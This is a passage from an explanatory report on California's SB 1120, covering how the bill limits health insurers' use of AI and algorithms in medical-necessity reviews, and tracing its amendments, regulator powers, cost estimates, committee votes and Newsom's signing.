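The old wording, though awkward, concerned precautions, so an insurer that had tested its tool carefully could argue that it had complied even if a patient was later hurt. The new wording concerns results and has no exception for reasonable care. That makes it stricter once harm has occurred but weaker before then, because a dangerous tool that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't breach it. The phrase "directly or indirectly" makes the standard very broad on paper. If a tool steers a reviewer toward a wrongful refusal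 and the patient gets worse, the tool has arguably caused harm indirectly, even though a doctor made the decision. No medical software could meet this standard every time, so regulators will probably have to interpret it as requiring some degree of fault.

### Which insurers, tools and reviews the law covers

Becker extended the bill to dental plans on June 10. The July 8 amendments covered every specialized health plan and specialized health insurer, which would include those that sell only vision coverage. The August 22 text completed the change by replacing "dental" history and records with "other clinical" ones.

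The April text already applied to tools used "by or on behalf of" an insurer. The July 8 version made explicit that an insurer is responsible if it "contracts with or otherwise works through" a company that uses such a tool. That matters because insurers often buy these programs or outsource the reviews. Frances Walter's insurer, for example, had not developed nH Predict.

A June 10 amendment added the definition of artificial intelligence. It covers an "engineered or machine-based system" with varying autonomy that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence physical or virtual environments. The definition closely resembles a California Privacy Protection Agency draft that Mapile quoted in her analysis, but omits the draft's examples, such as large language models and facial recognition. It has little practical effect, because the law also covers any "algorithm,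 or other software tool", which it does not define.

Two changes on August 22 clarified which reviews the standards cover. The first expressly included reviews before, during and after care. The April standards probably covered all three already, since they applied to utilization review in general, but the new sentence removes any doubt about systems like PxDx, which review claims after care. The second change limited the standards to tools used for reviews based at least partly on medical necessity. They don't apply to a program that rejects a claim only because the policy excludes the treatment or because a form is missing.

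Medi-Cal is the main exception. Since August 22, the text has applied to Medi-Cal managed care plans only if the Department of Health Care Services obtains any necessary federal approvals and the law does not put federal funding at risk. Earlier versions had no such condition. The change protects the state's budget but makes safeguards for low-income patients depend on federal decisions.

### New powers for the regulators

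The August 22 amendments also require insurers to follow applicable HHS rules and guidance on AI. Within a year of a federal rule or guidance document, the state departments may issue guidance to implement that duty. This state guidance is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires public notice and comment before an agency adopts a rule. The exemption lets a department respond quickly to federal changes, but insurers and patients lose their usual chance to object. It covers only guidance on the duty to follow federal rules, so a department that wanted to define "group dataset" would probably need an ordinary regulation.

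Another paragraph of the law lets the departments sign contracts to implement the software rules without competitive bidding or review by the Department of General Services, the state's purchasing agency. The law does not specify what work the contracts would cover. The departments would most likely use them to hire outside experts to examine insurers' software, which few state employees are trained to do.

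All of these changes were made on August 22, when the bill was already on the Assembly floor. The next day's amendments dealt only with the ban on denial. The legislative analyses list the August changes but not who requested them. State departments had the most to gain from the new powers, and insurers from the narrower clauses on discrimination and inspection, but that does not show that either group proposed the changes.

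### How the Department of Insurance reads the fairness standard

The first state guidance could draw on a federal rule that HHS published on May 6, 2024, while SB 1120 was still in the Senate. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programs. The California Department of Insurance published *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) on May 5, 2025, just inside the one-year limit.

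The department interprets "fairly and equitably applied" according to that rule. HHS had explained that its provisions on "patient care decision support tools" cover software for utilization management, prior authorization and medical necessity analysis. The provisions prohibit discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and require continuing efforts to identify and reduce the risk of it. On this reading, the vague demand for fairness becomes a duty to keep looking for bias, which partly replaces the check that Becker left out in April.

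The guidance is less clear about who has this duty. It concludes that the federal requirements "apply to decision support tools" under SB 1120, which suggests that they cover every insurer the department regulates. But its last section applies them only to "covered entities", meaning health businesses that receive federal money, and adds that nothing prohibits other insurers from complying. The narrower reading is probably right, because SB 1120 refers only to "applicable" federal rules. Federal money includes advance tax credits paid through Covered California, the state's insurance marketplace, so an insurer that sells plans there would normally be a covered entity. Those insurers already had this duty under federal law, so SB 1120 mainly adds a state regulator that can enforce it.

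In its guidance on the other standards, the California Department of Insurance mostly repeats the statute. It does not define "group dataset", explain what counts as indirect harm or set an interval for reviews. The guidance does not apply to health plans, but the Department of Managed Health Care has the same power to issue guidance for them.

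## Costs, votes and the governor's signature

The Department of Managed Health Care expected to spend millions of dollars a year enforcing SB 1120. The bill therefore had to pass each house's appropriations committee as well as its policy committees. No committee member voted against it, although the governor's Department of Finance opposed it.

### Two passes through the suspense file

When a bill would cost the state a significant amount, an appropriations committee usually places it on its suspense file. The committee later decides on all the bills in the file together, and those it doesn't release normally die. The file can hold many bills. At a later hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Senator Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, had 285 measures on her agenda and sent all but three toward the suspense file. The legislators carrying those measures had waived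 their presentations.

The Senate committee placed SB 1120 on the file on April 22, 2024, and released it on May 16. Becker sat on the committee and voted for his own bill. The Assembly committee placed the bill on its file on August 7 and released it on August 15. Neither committee changed the text.

Other bills on insurers' reviews did not get that far. In 2022 the Assembly committee held SB 250 on its suspense file. That bill would have excused doctors from prior authorization if an insurer approved at least 80% of their requests. A later bill with a 90% threshold, SB 516, also failed. The California Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap Up* (2025) attributes this to cost and implementation concerns raised by the Department of Managed Health Care, whose estimates also sent SB 1120 to the suspense file.

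### What the department expected to spend

The department gave the Legislature two sets of figures in 2024, and CalMatters reproduces both. After the bill became law, the department asked for much less than either, according to a May 2025 agenda of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2025).

| Fiscal year | Estimate in the Senate | Estimate in the Assembly | Difference | Request after enactment |
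|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $18,000 | $18,000 | None | – |
| 2025–26 | $4.67 million | $2.44 million | $2.23 million | $761,000 |
| 2026–27 | $4.19 million | $2.46 million | $1.73 million | $740,000 |
| 2027–28 | $3.78 million | $2.51 million | $1.27 million | $740,000 |
| 2028–29 | $4.78 million | $3.51 million | $1.27 million | $740,000 |
| 2029–30 and each year after | $4.78 million | $3.51 million | $1.27 million | $740,000 |

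The Senate committee's analysis gave only totals, while the Assembly's described the work behind the lower figures. The department's lawyers would write a legal memorandum and regulations. Its Office of Plan Monitoring would revise its methods for surveying, or inspecting, health plans and would review the plans' documents on utilization review. That office expected to refer 20 more cases a year, starting in 2026–27, to the Office of Enforcement, which would need money for expert witnesses, court reporting and trials. The department would also have to pay for software licenses.

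The Department of Insurance, which had to enforce nearly the same rules for disability insurers, expected to spend $840 in the first year and $13,000 in the second. It regulates a smaller part of the market, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the two departments must also have made very different assumptions about how much new work the law required.

### Why the estimate fell

Between the two estimates, the Assembly deleted the same-specialty requirement. This is an obvious possible reason for the drop, because the department would no longer have had to check whether each reviewer's specialty matched the requesting provider's. But none of the legislative analyses gives a reason for the lower figures, and without a breakdown of the Senate estimate, we can't tell which part of it shrank.

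Other amendments in the same period should have raised the cost, because they extended the bill to dental and other specialized plans, giving the department more companies to inspect.

The department's request after enactment is another reason to doubt that the bill's wording explains the figures. The August amendments added a ban for the department to enforce and gave it an explicit role in inspecting software. Yet its request for 2025–26 was less than a third of the Assembly estimate, and the long-term amount was about a fifth. The department may have changed its estimate of how many people it needed.

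The department asked for three positions. An attorney and a program specialist would work on regulations, and a second attorney would review health plans' documents and answer questions about compliance. The request also included $77,000 for clinical consultants, $15,000 for statisticians and $28,000 for software licenses. It included nothing for the Office of Enforcement, although the earlier estimate had included 20 referrals a year. The department could ask for that money later, but in May 2025 it was planning to write rules and inspect health plans without extra staff to prosecute violations.

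In the request, the department also described its job as making sure that only competent licensed professionals make "adverse" decisions, which suggests that it reads the law as allowing software to approve care by itself.

### The Department of Finance's objection

The Department of Finance, which advises the governor on the state budget, opposed the bill. Its opposition first appears in the Assembly's floor analysis of the July 8 text and is repeated unchanged in the analysis of the August 23 text. The department objected that the bill's costs were not in the state's fiscal plan and would strain departments already making cuts under the 2024 Budget Act. It also warned that insurers would probably pass the costs on in premiums, which would work against the state's goal of slowing the growth of health spending.

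The premium argument can be tested against the assessments on health plans that finance the Managed Care Fund, which would pay for the enforcement. By the Department of Managed Health Care's rule of thumb, each additional $1 million could add 2 cents per enrollee to the assessments on full-service plans and 1 cent to those on specialized plans. At $3.51 million a year, that is about 7 cents for a person in a full-service plan, or 28 cents for a family of four. A separate dental plan would add another 3.5 cents per person. Even the highest Senate estimate would add less than 10 cents, and the amount the department eventually requested would add about 1.5 cents.

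Nobody would notice such an increase. It would take about 14 bills as expensive as SB 1120 to add a dollar a year to the assessment for one person. Finance could reply that many bills add a few cents each, and it did make similar objections to other bills that year. The California Department of Finance's *SB 294* (2024) warns of unbudgeted costs and higher premiums in much the same words, and the department's *SB 999 2024 analysis* (2024) opposes a bill on utilization review because of its cost to the same fund.

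The rule of thumb leaves out what insurers would spend on reviewers, on testing their software, and on any care they would otherwise have refused. These costs could easily exceed the state's, but no committee analysis estimated them. Finance didn't rely on them in its warning about premiums, which it tied to the Managed Care Fund.

Its complaint about unbudgeted costs was correct but involved very little money at first. The two regulators together expected to spend less than $19,000 in 2024–25, the year covered by the budget the Legislature had just adopted. The larger costs would begin a year later, under a budget the Legislature had not yet written. The argument about strained departments was stronger, because new rules require staff even when insurers pay for them.

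Finance also mentioned ongoing costs to the General Fund, the state's main account, but the committee analyses list none. The most likely source of these costs is Medi-Cal, which Finance named as a possible General Fund pressure in its analysis of SB 999. SB 1120's August amendment on Medi-Cal may have reduced that risk, but Finance did not drop its objection.

### The votes

Members voted on several different versions of the bill. The tallies below come from the official history on CalMatters.

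| Date (2024) | Vote | Result | Text before members |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | Senate Health | 11–0 | April 1, with amendments |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations | 7–0 | April 15 |
| May 23 | Senate floor | 37–0, three not voting | April 15 |
| June 18 | Assembly Health | 16–0 | June 10, with amendments |
| July 2 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 11–0 | June 20, with amendments |
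| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations | 14–0, one not voting | July 8 |
| August 30 | Assembly floor | 76–0 | August 23 |
| August 31 | Senate concurrence | 40–0 | August 23 |

The last vote, on the final day of the session, was a concurrence, in which the first house accepts the second house's amendments.

Boughton's analysis for that vote gives the Assembly result as 60–0 and notes that no roll call was available. It is time-stamped 5:27 p.m. on August 30, the day the Assembly voted, so she was probably working from an early count. The official count is 76–0.

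The Senate passed the bill in May on a special consent calendar, a list of bills that a house expects to pass without debate. The insurers' associations still formally opposed the bill at the time. In July the Assembly privacy committee recommended it for the Assembly's consent calendar, but it went to the suspense file instead because of its cost.

The unanimous votes show that the bill had support from both parties and that no legislator wanted to go on record against it. There is little sign that abstentions hid dissent. All 40 senators voted for concurrence, including the three who had not voted in May (Ben Allen, Bob Archuleta and Josh Newman), so those three were more likely absent than opposed in May.

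The vote tallies show much less about the details, which were bargained over mainly through amendments. The Senate approved a bill with a same-specialty requirement in May and one without it in August. Senators first voted on the explicit ban on denial by software on the final day.

### The signature

The bill reached Newsom on September 11. Two days earlier, the California Medical Association (2024) had listed it among four priority bills awaiting his signature and told members that it required physicians, "not AI", to make final decisions about treatment. That overstated the bill, which governs only what insurers cover.

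Newsom signed SB 1120 on September 28, and it became Chapter 879 of the Statutes of 2024. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*.

Newsom does not seem to have issued a signing message, so his reasons for overriding his finance department must be inferred. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published the next day, lists SB 1120 among the generative AI bills he had signed. Its one-sentence description of the bill mentions patients' individual circumstances and provider decision-making but omits the ban on denial by software. It also links to a signing message for SB 896 and to his veto of SB 1047, which would have made AI companies liable for catastrophic harms from their models.

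Newsom's criticism of SB 1047 may help explain why he signed SB 1120. He objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards even to basic functions, without considering whether an AI system was used in "high-risk environments" or for "critical decision-making". SB 1120 regulates one consequential use of software, which fits the approach he said he preferred. By September, legislators had also removed the specialty requirement that most resembled AB 1880, which he had vetoed in 2022.

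SB 1047 drew most of the public's attention, and Ninan (2024), writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, observed that SB 1120 and two other new laws on health care AI and data privacy had received comparatively little. The California Medical Association (2024) announced the signing the same day. Becker said that AI "should never replace the expertise and judgment of physicians", the Mountain View Voice reported. The insurers' associations appear to have made no public statement. Interest grew in December, after a gunman killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, in Manhattan. Palo Alto Online's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* linked the law to the scrutiny of insurers that followed.

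### SB 306 and the law's standing in 2026

Senator Josh Becker and CMA next pursued SB 306, which Newsom signed in 2025. It requires health plans to report data on prior authorization every year and lets the Department of Managed Health Care end the practice for particular services. *Governor Signs Legislation to Streamline Critical Healthcare Access*, from Becker's office, says the department will exempt services from prior authorization if plans approve them at least 90% of the time. CMA's wrap-up describes SB 306 as one of four bills designed to be cheap for the department to implement. Another of the four, AB 510, would have required a reviewer of the same or a similar specialty for appeals, but it stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. When SB 1120 passed, Pluribus News' *Calif. sets guardrails for AI in health care* described California as one of the first states to regulate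 AI in health care. Becker's office has since claimed in *Becker Announces the "Honoring Physician Decisions Act"* that other states are adopting the law's approach. By May 2026, KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) could discuss both state and federal protections. KFF also reported that Congress was considering AI legislation, and SB 1120's future may depend partly on it.
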